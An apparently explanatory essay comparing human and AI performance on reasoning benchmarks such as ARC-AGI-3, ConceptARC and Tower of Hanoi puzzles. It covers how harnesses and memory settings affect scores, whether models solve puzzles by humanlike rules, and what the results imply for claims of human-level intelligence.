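ARC Prize tested models this way to find out how a general system copes with a task that nobody prepared it for, like a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. If each developer could add software, the score would partly measure the developer's ingenuity. A common interface also lets buyers and researchers compare models from different companies. The model can still keep a record of what it has learned, because whatever it writes in its reply comes back on the next turn. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with that.

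OpenAI replies that the bare harness is an unusual condition for its models. It trains them to reason privately and keep that reasoning as they work, and it runs them the same way in its products. A model that has always had access to its earlier reasoning has had little need to copy it into its notes.

The instructions at launch told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but not that everything else would disappear. A person who knew she was about to forget her thoughts would probably write much fuller notes. Adding one sentence of warning would be an easy way to find out how much of the gap comes from not knowing the rule.

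No human tester faced anything like this. The closest human equivalent would be a relay in which a new player takes over after every move, with only the record of recent moves and the last player's notes. Firestone's second suggestion, putting the machine's limits on people, would mean running such a relay. Relay players would very likely finish a public game in well under 42% of attempts, the rate for ordinary testers, but none of the published ARC studies has tried this.

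The provider's settings are closer to what people had, though more generous in one respect. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but not word for word, and they had no scratch pad to write it down on during the test.

| | Human testers | Standard harness | Provider's settings | Program-writing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier thoughts | Own memory | Only what the model puts in its notes | Kept, summarised when long | Kept in files |
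| Earlier screens | Own memory | Recent ones | Kept, summarised when long | Full log that code can search |
| Written notes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running code | No | Not provided | Not provided | Yes |

The entry for earlier screens under the Standard harness is based on OpenAI's description from July. "Not provided" means the harness supplies no tools. A commercial model could still run tools on its company's servers, where ARC Prize can't see them.

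Using the same harness for every model also makes scores less comparable than it seems to, because a harness can suit some models better than others. On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the providers' settings it is about two points behind. Fable may simply be better at writing useful notes to itself. That ability is worth measuring, but a reader who sees only the standard scores could easily mistake it for a better understanding of the games.

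Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's criticism. According to The Decoder, he still rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since added both harnesses to its testing policy.

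This is a sensible outcome, because the two scores measure different things. The provider-setting score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score shows whether the model can also organise its own memory with very little help, which matters to anyone who plans to run it in simple software.

### Writing a program of the game

Other harnesses give the model far more than memory. In one common design, the model makes some moves and saves every screen. It then writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and a move. The harness or the model replays the recorded moves through the program, and the model corrects the code wherever a prediction is wrong. Once the program is accurate, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence of moves, then play that sequence in the real game. The search can try thousands of moves, none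 of which count towards the model's score.

ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra write its own programs in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code in a closed-off environment. In tu93, a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers couldn't run code.

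These harnesses combine several kinds of help, so we can't tell from a high score which of them mattered. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tries to separate their effects by comparing four versions of one agent. The first describes the game in words. The second writes a program that simulates it, the third also simplifies that program at regular intervals, and the fourth must make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly. All four play the same public games with the same models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

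An agent can have code tools and still score low. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 run in which the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent program, to play the public games with memory and code tools. OpenClaw scored 5.2%. Another entry from the same week scored 63.1%, but it carried what it had learned from one game to the next.

Much higher scores came later in the year. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that wrote 734 scripts for 25 games. The agent used the PRO-LONG method, which keeps the whole history in a log outside the model and fetches only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG used between a sixth and a quarter as many billed tokens as two harnesses that were more specialised and had similar scores. According to Faisal, a harness that Alexis Fox and colleagues built on the same idea won first place in this year's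 ARC Prize paper track.

In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels with a perfect score. Models from the GPT-5.6 family have now scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 100% on the same 25 games within about two months. The last figure is much weaker evidence about the model than the other two, because agents in Bedi's project learn from one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, scored 96.4% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A person with a walkthrough would also do very well, but they would not be working the games out for the first time.

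Bedi adds that Gemini beat a "human baseline" of 95.4. The average tester can't have scored near that, since OpenAI's estimate for the same games is 48%.

Strands Agents and Bedi's company, Agno, both make software for building agents, so they have an interest in showing that a harness makes a large difference. A bigger problem is that they used the public games. Anyone can study these games while designing a harness, so ARC Prize does not treat scores on them as a measure of progress.

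Hidden games are a better test of such software. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, in a round that closed on 30 June 2026, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that the company went on to win the year's contest with 72.56%. If its final entry worked the same way, a small model with good software scored higher on hidden games than GPT-6 Astra did with the Standard harness, though the contest and the leaderboard use different sets of hidden games.

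### One harness and two games

ARC Prize had noticed before the launch how much harnesses could affect scores. It asked outside researchers to build general harnesses using three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

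*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the text format of the screens didn't hold the models back, because Opus 4.6 nearly got full marks on TR87 in that format. This is convincing, at least for TR87. The best official score at launch, 0.5%, therefore came from a model that could already master at least one game under better conditions.

The example doesn't support the other conclusion well, which is that a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over from games its designers have seen to games they haven't. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers worked with, so by the paper's own account the harness carried over to one unseen game and failed on another, BP35. A fairer reading is that help with memory and code was enough for TR87, while BP35 required something that Opus 4.6 lacked or that this harness didn't bring out.

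### A thousand moves without a slip

The required form of the answer can lower a score too. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

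2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal one meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most, but fewer than 80%, of the seven-disc towers and hardly any with eight discs. Their reasoning got shorter as the towers approached the size where the models failed, even though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

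Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. He argued that the test counted a failure to write out every move as a failure to reason. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and some wrote that they would stop listing moves because the pattern was clear. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, models produced it easily.

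The token limit explains the failures on the largest towers but not those on eight discs. If a move takes about ten tokens, a solution takes roughly 2,500 tokens for eight discs and about 10,000 for ten. The list of moves alone exceeds the limit only with 13 or more discs.

An accumulation of small errors doesn't fully explain the collapse either. A model that solves 80% of seven-disc towers gets about 99.8% of its moves right. At that rate it should solve 64% of eight-disc towers and 17% of ten-disc ones, but the actual decline was much steeper. Deliberately stopping early could account for some of the difference.

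The program is less impressive than it sounds, because many programming textbooks include it and a model could reproduce it from memory. Lawsen later said that his reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

His objection to another of Apple's puzzles, a river crossing, was stronger. Several pairs of people have to get across under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers included such cases and counted every answer as a failure, even if a model correctly said "impossible". However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

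In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the obstacles, as Firestone recommends. They let models solve the tower a few moves at a time, so that no answer was long, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. On river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The set-up therefore explains the apparent collapse on the river crossing, but only part of the difficulty with the tower.

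In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system of language models with a more elaborate harness had also solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without an error. Each call to a model was given the current position and a procedure to follow, and chose only the next move. Several calls voted on each move. The models did these small steps reliably, but people had decided how to divide the task into them.

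None of these studies tested any people. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who considered Apple's results very damaging for language models, conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. A fair control group would have to type the same list of 255 moves without a tower to look at, and get no credit for a list with one error. Many careful adults would probably fail, and few would finish the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs. The models also solved the small towers that people find easy.

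### What to match, or at least disclose

Where people and models can't get the closely matched tasks that Cowley and colleagues recommend, readers need to know about the differences that can change a score:

- **The input.** Whether the solver gets a picture or text, and how many earlier screens it can still consult.
- **Memory.** Which thoughts, notes and summaries survive from one step to the next, and whether the instructions tell the solver what will be lost.
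- **Tools.** Whether people or models may use paper, code or search.
- **Limits.** How much time, how many moves and how much text are allowed, with a check that a correct answer exists and fits.
- **Preparation.** Who designed the harness, which test items they had seen, and whether anything carries over from earlier attempts.
- **Selection.** How many runs and effort settings the testers tried, what they cost, and whether the published score is the average or the best.

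## Do people and models solve the same puzzle in the same way?

Even under matched conditions, two solvers can get the same score by different methods. Suppose a puzzle shows a row of three colours, and the rule is to output the middle one. A model receives the colours as numbers, say 2, 5 and 8. The number in the middle position is 5, which is also the second-smallest, so a solver that wrongly picks the second-smallest number still gets this row right. It gets the row 8, 2, 5 wrong, because it answers 5 again when the middle number is 2.

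Examiners rarely worry that a person will pass a test without understanding the material, because they know how people tend to go wrong and can expose the usual mistakes with a few well-chosen questions. But a model with an unusual misunderstanding may pass all of those questions and then fail on a slightly different task. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) builds on an argument by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues that a benchmark shows understanding only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

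### Right answers from unintended rules

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) grouped colour-grid puzzles by concept so that such shortcuts would eventually fail. Each of the 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", has ten tasks with three test grids each. A shortcut might solve one task, but probably not every task for that concept. For sameness, one task keeps only objects with the same shape, another keeps lines that run in the same direction, and a third compares two halves of a grid.

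People solved an average of 91% of the test grids within three attempts. GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts. The human average excludes 67 of the 482 participants, mostly because their explanations were empty or nonsensical.

Two years later, models had caught up with people in giving correct answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three newer models the same 480 test grids as text and also asked them to state the rule in words. They compared these rules with those people had written in the 2023 study, and judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong.

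| | Right on the first try | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person described the rule that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, which is arbitrary, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In a task about the middle colour, Claude's rule was close to "take the second-smallest number", which happened to give the right answer.

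The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of people's right answers came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on shortcuts, the human share would be 26%, just below o3's. If only right answers with the intended rule count, o3 scores at most 55% and people score between 54% and 68%. People were therefore probably ahead on this measure, though o3 scored higher when all right answers count.

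Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how a solver found the answer. But a model could still have reached its answer another way and then written a rule to fit it.

The form of the puzzle may explain part of the difference. People saw colours, which they had no reason to put in numerical order, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts. The pattern reversed when the models received pictures. o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so its score overstated its grasp of the rules with text and understated it with pictures.

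In a preliminary test, the same team replaced each digit in the ARC puzzles with a punctuation mark. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers think training on ARC tasks fitted the model too closely to the digits. But punctuation may also split into tokens less neatly, which would make the grids harder to read even for a model that used no shortcuts.

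### One rule, ten grids

A solver that has the right rule and applies it reliably should solve every grid the rule covers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per task. The best openly published model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved all ten grids in 23% of the tasks, some but not all in 70%, and none in 7%.

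The model may have found a partial rule that fails when a grid contains an exception. Or it may have found the right rule but made mistakes applying it. A solver that uses the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. People would make such mistakes too, but the study had no human participants.

One experiment supports the first explanation, at least for a small model trained only on these tasks. With three examples per task, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples, which rule out many more partial rules, it did so in 58%.

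Mondorf and colleagues also compared the numbers inside Qwen after it had read each task's examples. These were more alike for tasks that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for tasks that shared a concept. The model had evidently picked up some general structure, though not mainly the structure the benchmark's designers had in mind. The researchers haven't yet tested whether it uses this structure to solve the tasks.

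Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than fill in a grid. Beger and colleagues therefore designed PotARCin to test five other uses of a rule: writing it as a program, telling valid examples from invalid ones, making up a new example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from output to input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63 to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the usual way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model has more chances to fail on five tests than on one.

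They also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test of the same rule, the program agreed with the failed answer only 21% of the time. Low agreement is unsurprising, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, and the model took each test in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its program. The result shows that a model can state a rule correctly once and misapply it another time, but without a human comparison, we don't know whether people do this less often.

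### What wrong answers reveal

A wrong answer can be better evidence of a solver's method than a right one, because each grid puzzle has one official solution but many possible errors. In the 2023 study, Moskvichev and colleagues found that many human errors were near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. The errors of GPT-4 and two older puzzle-solving programs were harder to interpret.

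In the H-ARC study, LeGris and colleagues compared people's errors with those of two 2024 systems, one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. In wrong answers with the right grid size, people and both systems got an average of 19% of cells wrong. People's wrong answers differed from the systems' in 25% of cells, so the researchers concluded that the errors were substantially different. The 25% figure isn't enough to show this. Two grids that each have 19% of their cells wrong would differ in 38% if they had no wrong cells in common, so these errors must have overlapped. Two people's wrong answers might also differ in 25% of cells, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

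The grid was the wrong size in 27 to 32% of people's wrong answers, compared with 8 to 10% of the systems'. About 10% of people's wrong answers copied a grid already on the screen, compared with 2 to 4% of the systems'. Copying is often a way of giving up, so it may reflect motivation more than reasoning.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rule behind each error. They started with a short program that solves the task and had a language model edit a few lines. If the edited program produced the same wrong answer as a person or a model, they kept it as a possible explanation. They found such programs for 51 to 63% of the models' errors and for 49% of the human errors they analysed, which excluded near misses and simple copies.

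In one task, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer made the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so the people who chose it may have settled on a rule before checking it against every example. In about 2% of the reconstructed human errors, the person's rule fit all the examples and was arguably as valid as the official one.

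Models and people made similar mistakes. For both groups, the reconstructed rules were simpler than the correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for their method's bias toward short programs. The most common error in both groups was using the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its shape. Statistical classifiers could barely distinguish people's errors from those of Qwen3.5-27B or of GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, both of which solved more tasks than people do on a first attempt.

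But the method could only replace or remove lines, not add them, so it probably missed many errors that came from overcomplicated rules, such as Gemini's rule about size and colour number. The half of the errors that the method couldn't reconstruct may therefore include some of the largest differences between people and models.

People and models also failed on different tasks. Across 400 tasks, the rank correlation between people's and models' success was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Even errors that look alike may have different causes, as with the worded questions about soup and stew.

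### Thinking aloud

For the ARC-AGI-3 games, there are records of what players were thinking before they succeeded or failed. In their October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues compared 144 successful runs by 64 people, who thought aloud, with 250 published model runs on the same 25 games. They listed 354 rules in the games and relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to identify when players recognised a rule, what their moves were for and what they got wrong. The model figures below are for successful runs, of which 119 used one of three harnesses.

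| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a rough, qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking moves that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking moves without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking moves of more than one kind | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong conclusions about a rule that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

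In the maze game TU93, one person described an enemy as following the player's path and planned to lure it into a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy would be. A model playing the same game recorded an enemy's patrol as five row numbers and a cycle of eight moves.

The harnesses probably explain part of this difference. In two of the three, the model built a program of the game, which needs exact numbers. People who talk while playing have little reason to count cells aloud, and they may know more than they say.

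The difference in exploration is also less certain than it looks. More than a third of the models' information-seeking moves fell into several categories at once, compared with almost none of people's. If all of those moves included some exploration without a hypothesis, the models' share would be 46%, higher than people's.

The difference between speech and written logs is a larger problem when comparing errors. The models' logs contain nearly 50 times as many wrong conclusions per run as people's reports, but the models are very unlikely to have been wrong that much more often. They write down many more of their conclusions, so an annotator has more to check.

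Written logs can also leave out a lot. GPT-6 Astra finished all 25 games with its provider's memory settings, but its records showed it recognising only 41% of the rules it encountered. With the standard harness, it finished 12 games, and its records showed it recognising 78%. It surely understood the games no less well when it won all of them, but more of its reasoning was hidden.

The study left out people who failed, so it can't show whether rough descriptions or open exploration make success more likely. Some of the runs that GPT-5.6 Sol annotated were its own. The researchers checked 100 of its labels for when a player recognised a rule and found 97 correct. All 30 of the labels they checked for a move's purpose were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 88%. The annotation is probably good enough to show that both people and models use analogies and test hypotheses,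 but the exact differences between the two groups are much less certain.

### From mistaken games to exact notes

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 replays to describe how models failed earlier in 2026. On the hidden games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what a key did but not how it helped them win. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus had identified that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.

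The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated the matching game ls20 as the arcade game Breakout. People make such guesses too. One player saw a Mario pipe in BP35 but gave up the idea when it didn't work. Being able to drop an analogy may matter more than not using one. However, the think-aloud study left out people who failed the game, and some of them may have clung to a wrong analogy.

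In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake, so its first result was a poor guide to how it would do on the second.

The two models scored almost equally low but failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't act on it. In ar25, for example, its reasoning described objects moving as mirror images but kept comparing the game to others, such as Tetris and Pong. This contrast is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special test mode, not the runs that produced its score, and because coding agents did the first analysis, which a person then checked.

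By September, GPT-6 Astra was keeping much more precise notes. ARC Prize found that it had developed its own shorthand for the games. In s5i5, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed, in order, the changes the model planned to make to the parts with colours 8 and 10. In wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

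Few people would play a game this way. Exact notes make it easier to plan a sequence before moving, which may help explain why Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But the notes and the 96% may come from different runs. The 96% comes from runs with the provider's memory settings, under which ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that Astra keeps. The shorthand appears in notes that Astra chose to carry forward, which is what it does in the standard harness. It may have used a different method with the provider's settings.

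The think-aloud study suggests that models with harnesses save moves in two ways. They recognised a rule an average of 24 moves after it first took effect, compared with 91 for people. Once they had recognised all the relevant rules, they took another 49 moves to finish a level, while people took another 95. However, the researchers had told people to explain their thinking in detail and not to worry about speed. The second comparison also covers only about a fifth of the levels people finished, because the records for the others didn't show that the player had recognised every rule.

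### Does the method matter if the answer is right?

One view is that only reliable success matters. Someone who needs a grid filled in has no reason to care whether the solver thought about objects or coordinates. An unfamiliar method can be an advantage, as Beger and colleagues accept for scientific work such as finding new patterns in protein sequences.

The opposite view is that a different method undermines the comparison with people. Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles to measure a humanlike form of intelligence. If a model gets the right answers by sorting colour codes, even a high score is poor evidence of that kind of intelligence.

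Whether a model needs to solve puzzles the way people do depends on what its score is supposed to show. The method matters if the score is meant to show that the model reasons as people do, and the evidence for that so far is mixed. To show only that the model can solve a certain kind of puzzle, its method just has to work on puzzles of that kind that nobody has tried yet.

Researchers can test whether people and models solve a puzzle in the same way without knowing the method either uses. They can change the symbols, add more test grids for the same rule or ask the model to use the rule in another way. These tests are more dependable than a model's own explanation, which may be incomplete or wrong. The tests would be fairer if people took them too, since people also sometimes rely on unintended rules.

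ARC-AGI-3 already includes a test of this kind, because later levels add new rules and combine old ones. A lucky theory like Opus's in ka59 seldom works for a whole game. Astra's 99.9% on the hidden games is therefore good evidence that its methods work throughout games of this type, even if no person would use them.

It is weaker evidence about other types of task. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules, no randomness and clear goals, which makes them well suited to exact notes. Liu and colleagues suggest building games too complex to describe cell by cell, so that players would have to rely on rough descriptions. If people's looser way of thinking gives them an advantage over models, it should show up there.

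## What do the results show about claims of human-level intelligence?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg", presumably the company's president Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. AGI usually means AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. ARC Prize had measured Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but it declined to call the model AGI. Neither side disputed the score, but they disagreed about what counts as AGI.

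*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several kinds of definition of AGI to test the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if AGI means good performance on tasks. It failed under definitions that require a high place on a ladder of capabilities, a full profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning, and it couldn't be tested against economic definitions without data on jobs. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the details are open to argument, but better data about models won't make the definitions agree because they measure different things.

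### Three claims behind one phrase

"Human-level" can mean that a model matches people on every cognitive task, that it matches them on average, or that it learns new tasks as efficiently as they do. A puzzle result can settle one of these claims but barely affect another.

| Claim | What one fair failure shows | What one pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people on every cognitive task | The claim is false | One possible counterexample is gone |
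| Matches people on average | The average is a little lower | The average is a little higher |
| Learns new tasks as efficiently | It learned this task less well, if learning was the problem | It learned this task efficiently, if the task was new to it |

A model's failure on a puzzle is fair evidence against human-level intelligence if most people solve the puzzle, the model gets the same information and memory as they do, and it fails repeatedly. Elorian's question about the plough chains comes close to meeting these conditions, since three models each got it wrong three times. Elorian picked that example to make a point, which would bias an average, but a counterexample doesn't have to be typical. The gap of about 40 points between people and models on all 522 tasks of Humanity's Sixth Sense removes most of the remaining doubt. The models tested on it do not match people on every cognitive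 task.

Passing tests can never prove the every-task claim. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. If those games were a random sample of all games of that type, the model could still fail up to 5% of the others, because a model that fails one game in twenty has about a 6% chance of winning 55 in a row. The result sets no limit on the model's failure rate for other types of task.

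A model can match the human average across a set of benchmarks while doing far worse than people on one of them. If Humanity's Sixth Sense were one of 20 equally weighted benchmarks, a 40-point deficit on it would lower a model's average by two points relative to people's, and a lead of just over two points on each of the other 19 would cancel it. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so a model can be above the human average on one reasonable list and below it on another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". The phrase "jagged AGI" makes sense if AGI is defined by average performance, but it contradicts a definition that requires human-level performance on every task.

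Whether a failure supports the claim about learning depends on why the model failed. A model that can't see that a chain is taut has a problem with vision, and its mistake shows little about how fast it learns. The ARC-AGI-3 games test learning more directly, because the player starts without knowing the rules.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a chess program that beats everyone may have almost no intelligence if it needed millions of games to learn and can't learn anything else. Success counts for more when the task is very different from what the system has met before and the system needed little built-in knowledge and practice.

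ARC Prize has based several definitions of AGI on this idea. When it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it defined progress by the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and said AGI would arrive when nobody could find any more such tasks. In September 2026, it defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

A model can qualify as AGI under one of the 2025 and 2026 definitions but not the other. The question about the library shelf counts against calling the models AGI under the 2025 definition, because people find it easy and models fail it. Under the 2026 definition, we would also need to know whether a model could learn to judge shelves with as little practice as a person needs, and nobody has tested that.

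The 2025 definition also depends on who searches for easy tasks that defeat AI. Such tasks could seem not to exist because nobody had tried the right ones, as with the shelves and chains before October 2026.

Comparisons of efficiency also depend on when counting starts. Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the human reference, but move counts cover only the learning that happens within a game, and both the model and the players brought a great deal of earlier learning to it. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge into account, but there is no common unit for measuring what a person learns in childhood and what a model learns in training.

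### One score for each ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to ten points. GPT-5 scored ten for mathematics, ten for reading and writing, four for vision and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57, compared with 27 for GPT-4.

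Both models are old now, so their scores mostly show how the method works. Although the total is an average, only 100% counts as AGI. A model with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90% and not qualify. Calling a model AGI under this definition is therefore a version of the claim that it matches people on every task, limited to a fixed list of abilities.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. A family of averages with an adjustable exponent p can express this. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, the average is

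((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the score is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½, weak abilities count for more, and it gets 49%. As p approaches zero, its score falls to zero because it scores zero on one ability. The same ten results can therefore put GPT-5 at more than half of human ability or at zero, depending on p.

A real well-educated adult might not reach 100% either. One of the sample questions asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, and other parts test calculus, rhythm and reaction time. Hendrycks and colleagues say they include only abilities that educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But even if most educated adults have each ability, few may have all of them. If 80% had each of the ten abilities, and the abilities were unrelated, only 11% would have all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated,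 so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be well under half.

The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning and social cognition, and places a model within the range of human scores on each instead of giving it a single total. A model that scores below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A model above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match nearly anyone in the sample.

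Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one adult in eleven would be. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A model below the median on one faculty therefore has that in common with most people, who are below it on at least one. Burnell and colleagues describe a model above all ten medians as matching at least half of the human sample, which is true for each faculty separately. But with correlations of 0.5, a model exactly at the median on every faculty would equal or beat only about one person in eleven on all ten.

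An easy puzzle can help place a model on one of these scales, but not all of them. Failure on the shelf and chain questions suggests a weakness in perception or spatial reasoning. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), so nobody can fill in a complete profile yet.

### The case that AI already has human-level intelligence

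In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Because of the word "almost", a system can fail at a single task and still meet this definition.

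Johnson, writing for their university, sets out the argument that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, because individual people don't meet those standards. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any people achieve. The four researchers thought that models had reached the first two tiers, and Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

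The best part of this argument is its demand that we judge models and people by the same standard. We call colleagues intelligent without examining their neurons, and we don't change our minds when they make odd mistakes. But the argument was weaker in February than it is now. In March, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. Learning unfamiliar games is a whole class of cognitive tasks, so this was more than an isolated failure, but six months later that class no longer counted against the claim of human-level intelligence.

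The four also address Chollet's idea of intelligence. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who needed one year. The example shows that efficiency doesn't affect how much skill someone has today, but Chollet's definition is about the skills a system could acquire next. If both players took up a new game, we would expect the faster learner to be ahead for some time.

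### Replies about behaviour and mechanism

Several critics argue that behaviour alone does not establish intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of a giant look-up table that could in principle store a good reply to every possible typed message, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that when we judge people, we also know that a human brain produced the behaviour, and that this is relevant evidence rather than a bias.

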